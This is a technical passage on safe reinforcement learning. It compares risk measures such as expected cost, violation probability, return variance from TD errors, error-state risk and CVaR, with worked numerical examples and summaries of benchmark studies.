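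Two policies can look equally safe under one of these constraints and very different under another. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps, each violation counts as 1, and there is no discounting. Policy A commits no violations in nine runs out of ten and 10 violations in the tenth, always at steps 41 to 50. Policy B commits exactly one violation in every run, at a random step.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
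|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one violation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Highest expected cost at any step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Highest cumulative cost in any run | 10 | 1 |

A limit of 1 on expected cumulative cost allows both policies. A limit of 0.2 on the probability of any violation allows only A, while a limit of 0.05 on the expected cost at each step allows only B. A limit of 5 on the cost of every run also allows only B, and a ban on all violations allows neither. A is clearly better if one violation means a dead patient, but the designer should prefer B if a violation is a brief overload that a machine can survive once but not ten times in a row.

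Expected cumulative cost is among the most popular choices, according to Wachi and colleagues, largely because it has the same form as expected return. An agent can learn it with the same TD methods and train on the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The agent may exceed the limit while the algorithm is still adjusting λ, so a constraint on the final policy does not by itself make training safe. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee covers training, but it also applies to expected cost. With a limit of 1 and no discounting, both A and B would satisfy the constraint.

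The probability of ever entering the set is harder to constrain directly. Wachi and colleagues report that most work uses approximations, such as limiting the expected number of violations. Limiting the expected number is safe because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds it, but it can be far too strict. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.1 this way, the designer must limit the expected number to 0.1, which rules out A even though A meets the original requirement exactly.

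The strictest requirement is that the agent is certain to stay safe, and in many environments this is impossible. For example, if wind disturbances are normally distributed, a gust can be arbitrarily strong, so no controller can rule out a crash. For this reason, Moldovan and Abbeel allow the probability of returning to be below 1. No exploration policy could guarantee returning on their Martian terrain.

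## When one definition can be rewritten as another

Some definitions of risk can be rewritten as others. When an agent's values are exact, its TD errors determine the variance of its return. Error-state risk is the expected return of a second reward signal. These relationships let an agent learn one kind of risk with methods designed for another. Each holds only under certain conditions, and some conversions need information that only the designer can supply.

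### From TD errors to return variance

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy and its values are exact. Substituting R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1} for the return splits its distance from the expected value into two parts:

G_t − V(S_t) = δ_t + γ(G_{t+1} − V(S_{t+1}))

The first part is the TD error, which is the luck of this step. The second is the discounted luck of the rest of the run. Splitting the second part in the same way, step after step, gives

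G_0 − V(S_0) = δ_0 + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 + …

The variance is the expected square of this sum. Squaring it produces a square for every step and a product for every pair of steps, such as 2γδ_0δ_1. The products average zero. By the time the agent takes its second step, δ_0 is a fixed number, and with exact values δ_1 averages zero whatever that number is. Only the squares remain:

Var^π(s) = E[δ_0² + γ²δ_1² + γ⁴δ_2² + … | S_0 = s]

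The squared error at step t is weighted by γ^{2t}. This result goes back to Sobel's 1982 recursion, which *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extends to segments of several steps.

For example, suppose γ = 1 and a task has two steps. The first leads with equal probability to a state worth 16 or a state worth 4, so the starting state is worth 10 and the error is +6 or −6. The second gives a reward 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, so its error is +2 or −2. The squared errors of the two steps are 36 and 4, which add up to 40. The four possible returns are 18, 14, 6 and 2, and their variance, the average squared distance from 10, is also 40.

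Controllability at the starting state is −6, which doesn't reflect the noise in the second step. It would still be −6 if the second-step errors were ±20, which would make the return variance 436. When the values are exact, the square of controllability is a lower bound on the return variance, because the average of δ² is at least the square of the average of |δ|. Here that bound is 36.

The identity also reproduces the variances in the earlier two-state example without second moments. From state B, the error is +4 if the agent stays and −4 if it finishes. The squared error is 16 either way, so Var(B) = 16 + ½Var(B), which gives Var(B) = 32. From state A, the error is +6 with probability ¼ and −2 otherwise. The squared error averages 12, so Var(A) = 12 + ¼ × 32 = 20.

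The methods above evaluate a given policy but do not show how to find one with low variance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, raising the value of a later state never lowers the value of earlier ones. But lowering the variance of a later state can raise the variance of an earlier one because, as *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2024) notes, the operator in Sobel's equation is not monotone. Suppose the agent is equally likely to arrive in X, which pays 16, or in Y, where it can choose a certain 4 or an even gamble between 12 and 20. Choosing the certain 4 over the gamble lowers the variance in Y from 16 to 0 but raises the variance at the start from 8 to 36, because X and Y have the same expected payoff only if the agent gambles.

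### When the values are wrong

As with controllability, a wrong estimate can be mistaken for noise. If an action always gives a reward of 8 and the agent estimates 3, the squared TD error is 25, but the return variance is 0. In Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues treat the expected squared TD error as a variance because the average error converges to zero, but it may not be zero early in training.

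Wrong value estimates can also make the squared errors understate the true variance. In the two-step example, suppose the agent values the starting state correctly at 10 but estimates the next two states at 13 and 7 instead of 16 and 4, as could easily happen with a network that gives similar states similar values. The first errors shrink to ±3. The second errors become +5 or +1 after a good first step, and −1 or −5 after a bad one. The squares average 9 and 13, for a total of 22, little more than half the true variance. The missing 18 is the product term, which no longer averages zero because the two errors now tend to have the same sign.

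*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) bounds such mistakes. If the squared errors in the values and the average product of a TD error and the next value's error are all at most ε, the variance equation for a state is off by at most 3ε. In the example, ε is 9 and the equation for the starting state gives 9 + 4 = 13 instead of 40, so the error is 27, exactly 3ε. These errors can add up over a long run. With γ = 0.99, the weights γ^{2t} sum to about 50, so the total can reach about 150ε.

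### Learning the variance directly

The identity has the same form as the equation for an ordinary value, with δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. The agent can therefore learn variance by TD learning:

Var(S_t) ← Var(S_t) + α[δ_t² + γ²Var(S_{t+1}) − Var(S_t)]

The equation is not linear in the values and variances together, because δ² contains squared values. The agent avoids this problem by learning the values separately and treating the TD errors as given.

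Sherstan and colleagues compared this direct method with the indirect one, which learns the second moment and subtracts the squared mean. They first tested both on a chain of four states with random rewards, each with a mean and variance of 1. With equal step sizes, the methods did about equally well. When the step size for the values was ten times the one for the variance, the indirect estimate initially fell well below zero, because the second moment lagged behind the squared mean. The direct estimate averages squares, so it cannot become negative if it starts at zero. The indirect estimate was also noisier when the agent had the exact values from the start.

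They attribute the extra noise to the size of the second moment. If returns are equally likely to be 999 or 1,001, the variance is 1 but the second moment is 1,000,001. An error of 0.01 per cent in the second moment then changes the variance estimate by about 100. The problem would be far worse in helicopter tasks that penalise a crash by a million points.

Results were more mixed when the researchers deliberately gave the agent wrong values and never let it correct them. The direct estimates tended to be too high. The indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average, but varied so much that their squared error was still higher. The researchers had added a separate random error to each state's value, which mostly inflates TD errors, so the test does not cover the smoothing that hid noise in the example above. They also used only tables of values, not networks.

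The indirect method is still used. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) applies it online, storing two numbers per state, and derives how many transitions are enough to estimate the mean and variance to within a chosen error in every state.

### Penalising the variance during training

In an actor-critic method, the agent learns a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, which it uses to improve the policy. In *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) add a second critic that learns the variance of the return by the direct method. The agent maximises the value minus ψ times the variance, where ψ sets its aversion to risk. It learns the values fastest, the variance more slowly and the policy slowest, so that the TD errors are nearly right by the time the variance depends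 on them. Jain, Patil and colleagues proved that the method converges to a locally optimal policy when the estimates are stored in finite tables.

They tested it in a four-room grid like that of Safe Option-Critic, where they gave the rewards on frozen squares a standard deviation of 8. Over 100 training runs, the agent had about the same mean return as ordinary actor-critic and a much lower variance, because it took the hallway without frozen squares. The detour lowered the return only slightly, since γ was 0.99. Very high values of ψ again suppressed exploration and lowered the return.

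The experiments on simulated robots added the penalty to PPO, a standard training method. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported means, shows how much the variance would have fallen if the robot's returns had simply shrunk in proportion to the mean.

| Robot | Mean return, PPO | Mean return with penalty | Fall in variance | Fall from smaller returns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
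| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 93% | 22% |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 39% | 30% |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | 24% | 26% |

Only the HalfCheetah result is clear evidence of steadier behaviour. The Walker2d agent's returns varied about as much as before relative to their mean. An older method that estimates variance indirectly kept the mean return within 3 per cent of PPO's on all three robots but reduced the variance substantially only on HalfCheetah, by 50 per cent.

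The agent can also learn from data that a different policy collected, by multiplying later returns by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old one's. This keeps the mean correct, but Jain and colleagues penalise the variance of the reweighted return, which is a different quantity from the variance of the return under the new policy. Suppose the return is always 10, the data come from a policy that picks two actions equally often, and the new policy picks them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The reweighted returns are 12 and 8, with a variance of 4, although the actual return has zero variance.

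Over many steps, the reweighted variance can become infinite. In *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024) prove that it is finite if the average squared ratio stays below 1/γ² in every state. With γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1.02, and the 60–40 policy's average of 1.04 is already above it. In practice, they cap the ratios.

Jain and Precup's *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options* penalizes the full variance of the return when learning options. Unlike the penalty in Safe Option-Critic, this one includes noise later in the run. It also makes the agent more likely to end an option whose variance is above average. In four rooms, returns varied less over 50 trials. On three simulated robots, training runs with different random seeds ended up more alike, but this does not show that a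 single trained policy has a steadier return.

### Noise in the return and ignorance of its mean

Return variance measures randomness in outcomes, but it also determines how quickly an agent's uncertainty about a value shrinks. If an agent estimates a value by averaging the returns from n independent runs, the variance of its estimate is the return variance divided by n. Pan and Schölkopf used this identity to compare such averages with TD learning, in a simplified setting where the agent updates every state at once from n fresh samples. In the long run, the TD estimates vary no more than the averages. They often vary less, because each update uses estimates that earlier runs have improved.

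An agent that has to estimate values accurately therefore has a reason to choose actions with noisy returns. In the 2024 method of Jain, Hanna and Precup, the agent collects data for evaluating several policies at once and favours actions whose returns have a high variance. For a single policy, it takes each action in proportion to the policy's probability of choosing that action times the standard deviation of the return. If the policy picks two actions equally often and their standard deviations are 6 and 2, the agent takes the first one 75 per cent of the time. The direct estimator that helped another agent avoid noisy squares would steer this agent towards them.

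Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, convert in the opposite direction, using uncertainty about the mean as a substitute for return variance. They argue that a second critic needs extra memory and tuning, and that its errors can mislead the policy. In one version, the agent keeps ten copies of its table of values, each of which skips a random half of the transitions, and penalises actions on which the copies disagree. Another version measures how far each estimate has moved around its running average. Their methods reduced return variance by up to 83 per cent in test environments with a noisy region. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, the second version reduced the return's standard deviation by 63 per cent.

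The substitute is only approximate. An average of 100 payments, each with a variance of 36, has a variance of 0.36, so the designer can't carry over a weight chosen for true return variance. The convergence proof also requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. The ten copies then come to agree even where rewards remain random, so the penalty fades. The proof assumes only that the penalty stays bounded, not that it is accurate. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy may differ from the one a true variance penalty would produce.

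### Error-state risk as an expected cost

To turn a probability into a return, Geibel and Wysotzki add a second signal alongside the reward. It is 1 when the agent leaves an error state for an extra final state, and 0 at every other step. A run that meets an error therefore collects exactly 1, and any other run collects 0. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so without discounting

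ρ^π(s) = E[sum of the second signal | S_0 = s]

The signal occurs when the agent leaves an error state, so that the formula also gives 1 for a run that starts in an error state. The conversion is exact because the run ends at the first error. If the run continued, the sum would count every error.

Since risk is now a kind of value, it has its own TD errors, and the variance identity applies to them. The robot on the ledge has a risk of 0.1. At each step it falls with probability 0.02, for an error of +0.9, or reaches the far side with probability 0.18, for an error of −0.1. If it stays on the ledge, the error is 0. The squared errors average 0.018 per step, and the robot spends an average of five steps on the ledge, so they add up to 0.09 on average. This equals 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A designer who knows ρ therefore learns nothing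 more from the variance of the second signal.

### From a weight to a penalty

Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted score, ξ times the value minus the risk, is equivalent to a penalty in the reward. If both have the same discount factor, dividing the score by ξ gives

V^π(s) − ρ_γ^π(s)/ξ

which is the expected return in a task where each error costs an extra 1/ξ. Their grid experiment stopped at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. (They describe the agent as paying 1/ξ when it enters the error state. By their own definition the signal comes one step later, so the exact charge on entry is γ/ξ, or about 1.41 in the grid. Without discounting the two are equal.)

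A designer could therefore put the penalty into the reward and use ordinary Q-learning. The agent would learn a single number that combines value and risk. In the earlier example of three policies, the cautious one had a value of 5 and a risk of 0.02, and the fast one had a value of 10 and a risk of 0.12. With a penalty of 50, both have a penalised return of 4, so the designer would need a separate estimate of the risk to tell whether errors happen in 2 per cent of runs or 12 per cent.

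The penalty also doesn't cap the probability; it only lowers a policy's score in proportion to it. With a penalty of 60, the agent prefers the cautious policy. If the designer then doubles the task rewards but not the penalty, the cautious policy scores 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 and the fast one 20 − 7.2 = 12.8. The agent switches to the fast policy, and its risk rises sixfold. A threshold of 0.08 on the probability would rule out the fast policy in both cases.

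A variance penalty can't be added to the reward in this way. The penalty for entering an error state is a fixed number, but a squared TD error depends on the values, which change whenever the policy does. Jain and colleagues give this as the reason their agent needs a separate critic for the variance.

### Exact, approximate and impossible conversions

| From | To | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
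| Squared TD errors along the run | Return variance | Exact | Exact values, a fixed policy and weights of γ^{2t} |
| Controllability | Return variance | Lower bound | Exact values |
| Disagreement between value estimates | Return variance | Approximate | Noise that keeps the estimates unsettled |
| Error-state risk | Expected cost | Exact | No discounting, and runs that end at the first error |
| Weight ξ | Penalty for errors | Exact | The same discount factor for value and risk |
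| Penalty for errors | Risk threshold | Trial and error | A separate estimate of the risk |
| Rewards and TD errors | Error-state risk | Impossible | A list of error states |
| Error-state risk | Expected harm | Impossible | The harm that each error state causes |

No formula can compute error-state risk from rewards alone, because the risk also depends on which states the designer labels as errors. If the designer of Geibel and Wysotzki's grid relabels the squares along the left edge as harmless places to stop, every transition, reward, return and TD error stays the same, and so does every measure computed from them. The error-state risk falls, however, because some runs that used to count as errors no longer do.

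With a little more information, the designer can bound the error-state risk. Suppose every run that meets an error has a return at least 100 below the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the risk is then at most Var/(Var + 100²). For the two-step task with a variance of 40, the bound is 40/10,040, or about 0.4 per cent.

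## Where the definitions disagree and what each one requires

Agents that use different definitions of risk can choose differently in the same situation. Suppose an agent has to choose one of four routes, with γ = 1:

- Route A always pays 10. It then ends in an error state 5 per cent of the time and in a safe state otherwise, and the reward is the same either way.
- Route B pays 16 or 4 at once, with equal probability.
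- Route C pays nothing on its first step, then leads with equal probability to a state that pays 16 or a state that pays 4.
- Route D always pays 8, but the agent still estimates its value at 3.

The agent's estimates for A, B and C are already correct. A higher number in the table means more risk, except for the worst return, the κ value and exponential utility, where a lower number is worse.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Riskiest |
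|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a single reward, given state and action | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Variance from step to step | 0 | 36 | 43 | 0 | C |
| Return variance | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 | B and C |
| Law's entropy measure, λ = 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | C |
| Average absolute TD error on the first step, now | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 | B and C |
| The same, after learning | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | B and C |
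| Ignorance of the route's value | Low | Low | Low | High | D |
| Worst return | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 | B and C |
| Value under the κ rule, κ = 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | B and C |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | 10 | 8.30 | 8.30 | 8 | D |
| Error-state risk | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

Only route A is dangerous by error-state risk, yet every measure based on rewards or TD errors rates it safest or joint safest. Law's measure rates A as riskier than B and D, but only because A can end in two different states. It would give A the same score if the 5 per cent chance were of reaching a harmless side exit.

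B and C have the same distribution of returns and differ only in when the agent learns the outcome of the gamble. The variance of a single reward is zero for C because the payment arrives a step after the gamble. If risk is measured by variance from step to step, C is riskier than B because C's payments follow a reward of 0.

D has no randomness, but its first TD error is 5, so it initially looks almost as risky as B and C. With a step size of 0.1, the error falls below 1 after 16 tries. An agent that penalizes large errors may never make those tries, since D also has the lowest estimated value. Exponential utility also ranks D last, but because its certain reward is slightly too low for a mildly cautious agent to prefer it. At β = −0.2, the values of B and C fall to about 7.03, below D's.

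A designer who sets a risk threshold of 1 per cent rules out A. An agent that then maximises expected return takes B or C, the two routes with the highest return variance. If the designer also subtracts 0.1 times the variance, B and C score 6.4 and D scores 8, so D is the best choice for someone who wants to avoid both accidents and variable returns. But as long as the agent estimates D at 3, it chooses B or C. To find D, the agent needs a list of error states, a variance penalty and enough exploration to correct its estimate.

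### The κ rule on the feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki tested whether a cautious agent would avoid error states that do not affect the reward. They applied the κ rule, which gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, to their feed tank, where the error states are those that break a level limit.

The agent learned to keep the outflow at the ideal 0.8 whatever the value of κ. This policy has the best possible return, 0, in every run. Its best and worst cases are equal and its variance is zero, so an agent cannot improve on it by being more cautious. Based on the paper's inflow figures, however, the policy would break one of the level limits in about 43 per cent of runs.

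They concluded that the κ rule and variance-based methods are unsuited to this problem. The conclusion is right, but it follows from how they defined the reward. Any other method that used only this reward would have failed too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the κ rule works when accidents do lower the reward.

Geibel and Wysotzki also found that variance is a poor guide to danger on their grid. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. Without discounting, this is because a policy that earns the goal reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise gets nothing has a return variance of q(1 − q). A policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time therefore have the same variance, 0.0475. If every failure ends in an error state,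 the second policy has 19 times the error-state risk of the first.

The worst-case return does not distinguish the policies either, since every policy on the grid can return 0. An agent that maximises the mean minus a variance penalty would still choose the better of these two, because their means are 0.95 and 0.05. The example shows that low variance is not evidence of safety, but it does not show that a variance penalty makes an agent seek errors.

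### Putting a price on errors

A defender of the reward-based measures can fairly reply that the designer should have included violations in the reward. On the tank, even a small penalty would have been enough to make a safer controller better than the constant outflow. Geibel and Wysotzki's controller for 80 per cent reliability has an average squared deviation of 0.00758, compared with 0 for the constant outflow, but reduces the risk from about 43 to 20 per cent. It is therefore the better policy if the penalty per violation is more than about 0.033. Above about 0.12, the controller for 90 per cent reliability is better still. The penalty would also make the constant outflow's return variable, so κ could affect the agent's choice. Geibel and Wysotzki do not report such an experiment.

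A price does not make the definitions agree automatically. If an error on route A costs p, the route returns 10 − p in 5 per cent of runs and 10 in the rest. How large p must be for A to become the riskiest route depends on the measure:

| Measure | A is riskiest if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| Worst return | 6 |
| Value under the κ rule, κ = 0.5 | 22 |
| Return variance | 27.5 |
| Average absolute TD error | 63 |

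At a price of 30, A is the riskiest route by return variance but still safer than B and C by average absolute TD error. At a price of 100, all four measures agree with error-state risk. The error-state risk is 5 per cent at any price.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well a fixed weight on costs works in practice. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty and called a policy safe if its average cost per run stayed below 25. One version of the standard algorithm PPO subtracted the costs from the reward. Another, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusted the weight on the costs during training.

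| Method | Safe on easy tasks | Safe on medium tasks | Safe on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with a fixed price | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed penalty helped at every level but became less reliable as the tasks got harder. A different penalty might have worked better on a particular task, but the designer would have had to find it by trial and error. PPO-Lagrangian was safe far more often but tended to get low rewards. It had the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level, while a method that raises its penalty after violations had the highest in 8.

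### What the designer has to provide

The definitions need different information from the designer, and the methods that use them add further quantities for the agent to learn.

| Definition or method | What the designer supplies | What the agent learns besides values | Numbers to set | Can it prevent the first accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a single reward | Rewards that reflect harm immediately | Average reward for each state and action | Penalty weight | No |
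| Return variance | Rewards that reflect harm | Variance or second moment of the return | Penalty weight or limit | No |
| κ rule | Rewards that reflect harm | Nothing | κ | No |
| CVaR | Rewards that reflect harm | Quantiles, or estimates from whole runs | Fraction of outcomes | No |
| Controllability | Rewards that reflect harm | Average absolute TD error | w | Sometimes |
| Error-state risk, learned by trial | List of error states | Probability of error | ω | No |
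| Error-state risk with prior knowledge | List of error states and a belief about where actions lead | Model of the environment | Accepted risk and confidence | Yes |
| Distance from known states | Safe baseline policy | Stored cases | θ and σ | Yes |
| Lowest future reward | Rewards that reflect harm, and a backup policy or recorded data | Lowest reward that can follow | τ | Yes |
| Ability to return home | Home state and a belief about where actions lead | Model of the environment | δ | Yes |

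A "yes" in the last column holds only if the prior knowledge is correct. Early protection depends on that knowledge rather than on the definition of risk, which is why error-state risk appears in the table twice. Controllability is a partial exception because an agent can notice that its predictions are unreliable before anything goes wrong, but only for actions it has already tried.

Controllability and estimates of return variance based on TD errors also require accurate values.

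The κ rule is the easiest to add because it changes only the size of each update. Variance methods usually need another learned component, but Panda and colleagues still favour a variance penalty for manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want a single parameter they can interpret.

Choosing the number that a definition requires can be difficult. A plant manager can judge whether a 1 per cent chance of overflow is acceptable without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, but would struggle to say whether κ should be 0.5 or 0.8.

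A limit on a probability is easy to interpret but requires a lot of data. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that can limit either expected cumulative cost or the probability of ever leaving a safe set. If the first policy is safe, the method keeps later policies close to the limit with high probability. The remaining gap depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of runs per update.

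According to Mestres and colleagues' bound, the agent needs at least 88,000 runs per update to keep sampling error in the estimated probability within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence at each update. They trained policies in simulation and then used them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the theory's assumptions.

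*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a bound, and addresses the shortage of data when such violations are rare. If 1 per cent of runs exceed the bound and the agent collects 100 runs, the standard error of the observed frequency is about as large as the frequency itself. The paper shows that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR become unreliable in such cases. Its method instead uses the mean and variance of the cost to calculate an upper bound on the probability with Cantelli's inequality.

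This stability also makes the agent more cautious. If the cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the inequality allows up to a 10 per cent chance that it reaches 25. If the cost is also normally distributed, the true chance is only about 0.13 per cent. An agent that relies on the inequality and has a limit of 1 per cent would therefore reject a policy that easily meets that limit.

### The dangers that researchers study

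Villalobos-Arias and colleagues surveyed 72 published papers and identified 178 risk factors, meaning features of a task that the agent should avoid or mitigate.

| Type of risk factor | Number |
|---|---|
| Hazard states, which are unsafe but do not end the task | 36 |
| Death states, in which the agent fails its task | 32 |
| Random transitions | 22 |
| Constraints | 20 |
| Costs | 16 |
| Risks specific to one application | 14 |
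| Variance of the immediate reward | 10 |
| Six other types | 28 |

Hazard and death states make up 38 per cent of the total, and variance less than 6 per cent. The table counts features of the tasks, not the objectives of the agents, so the low figure for variance does not mean that few researchers penalise it. If a paper penalised return variance in a grid with holes, the holes would still count as hazard or death states. Among objectives, constraints were the most common, with 18 papers, and no paper used the worst case.

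Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could not assign a frequency to 35 of the risk factors, and none of the others had a frequency below 1 per cent. The experiments therefore mostly concern dangers that an agent meets often enough to learn from, but the accidents that worry an operator most may be much rarer.

They also distinguish domain risk from exploration risk. In domain risk, the same action in the same state could have led to something better. Exploration risk is an undesirable outcome that the agent has not yet explored enough. About half of the 178 factors involved only a lack of knowledge, and the other half also involved chance.

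In the four-route example, the payments of 4 on routes B and C are domain risks. Route D has a large TD error, but it is an exploration risk only if the designer considers a payment of 8 undesirable. The 5 per cent chance of reaching the error state on route A is a domain risk only if the designer gives that state a lower utility than the safe one. The definitions let the designer choose the utilities, but the designer still has to say which outcomes are bad.

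### What safety benchmarks measure

Most current benchmarks give the agent a separate cost signal and measure the average total cost per run, rather than return variance or error-state risk. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of robot simulations, in which the agent incurs costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. As with error-state risk, the designer has to decide beforehand what counts as harm, but the agent can incur costs many times in one run.

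Tomilin and colleagues judge safety only in this way, and list this as a limitation. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which covers practical problems in operations research, also uses average reward and average cost. It counts a task as reasonably solved if the reward is within 35 per cent of the optimum and the violation is below 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as keeping the expected cost of every policy the agent tries within the budget, and states that individual runs may exceed it.

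Other papers report a violation rate, but the term has no fixed meaning. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), it is the share of test runs with any violation, which is close to error-state risk. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often a training epoch's average cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30 per cent of training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also reports how far runs that break the limit exceed it.

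These measures can rank policies differently. Suppose the cost limit is 25. Policy X has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10, while policy Y has a cost of 20 in every run.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 10 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | 100 | 20 |
| Runs with any violation | 10% | 100% |
| Runs over the limit | 10% | 0% |
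| Average excess in runs over the limit | 75 | None |

X looks better by average cost and by the share of runs with any violation, and Y looks better by the other three measures. If each training epoch contained the same mixture of runs, the measure in *CSPO* would be zero for both.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) checked how much this matters for real algorithms in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the source of policy X. They tested five standard methods on three Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, with 100 runs per trained agent and a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

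Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they were unsafe by either measure. The two measures disagreed on one policy, whose cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth. In another set of experiments, an agent pushing a block had an average cost of only 8 overall but 76 in its worst tenth.

Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs that used four kinds of stronger constraint on two navigation tasks. Some of these constraints targeted the worst runs directly. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst runs stayed far over budget.

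The results were better on tasks in which a simulated robot had to run or walk without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method kept the worst runs within budget for every trained agent on three of four such tasks. On two tasks, they compared a penalty on average cost with one on the worst outcomes, and both worked. They suggest that success depends on whether the agent can reliably find behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. The evidence is limited because most results come from three training runs and all the successes were on running or walking tasks.

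### Comparisons on the same tasks

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compares cumulative cost with a survival probability, which is closer to error-state risk. In the agent's calculations, each violation has some chance of ending the run, although the real run may continue. The survival probability is the average of e^{−λG}, where G is the total violation up to a random end time set by the discount factor, and λ sets how severely violations count. When λ is very large, any violation ends survival, so the probability becomes 1 minus the discounted error-state risk.

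Two cases with the same survival probability can have very different average costs. Suppose λ is 0.1, and G is 0 in 90 per cent of runs and 100 in the rest. The survival probability is 0.90 and the average cost is 10. If G in the bad runs rises to 10,000, the average cost rises to 1,000 but the survival probability stays at 0.90. The two measures give equivalent limits if G follows an exponential distribution, because a single number then describes the whole distribution. Milosevic and colleagues report that the distribution of violations predicted where their method would do well on Safety Gymnasium. They recommend cumulative cost for resources such as fuel, where only the total matters, and survival for limits that apply at every moment, such as the force on a joint.

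*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* makes the widest comparison of return-based measures, testing nine measures of spread on the same tasks. In a maze with one noisy square, variance and semi-variance made training unstable, while the other seven measures led agents to the safe route. The interquantile range is the distance between a high and a low quantile. Agents trained with it learned slowly when the extreme rewards lay outside those two quantiles, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to avoid rare disasters.

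In a simulated moon landing with a noisy right half, agents landed on the left more than 80 per cent of the time when their measure of risk was Gini deviation, semi-deviation, the average distance from the mean, or the gap between the mean and CVaR. With standard deviation, they landed there less than 60 per cent of the time.

The researchers judged these agents partly by how often they avoided a noisy region that the researchers had chosen. The test therefore relied on a list of states to avoid, although the agents learned only from rewards. The test did not include agents that penalise TD errors or limit error-state risk. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank experiment compares the κ rule with error-state risk, and Tetteh and Fleming compare average cost with the worst runs. None of these studies trains agents with all three kinds of definition on the same tasks.
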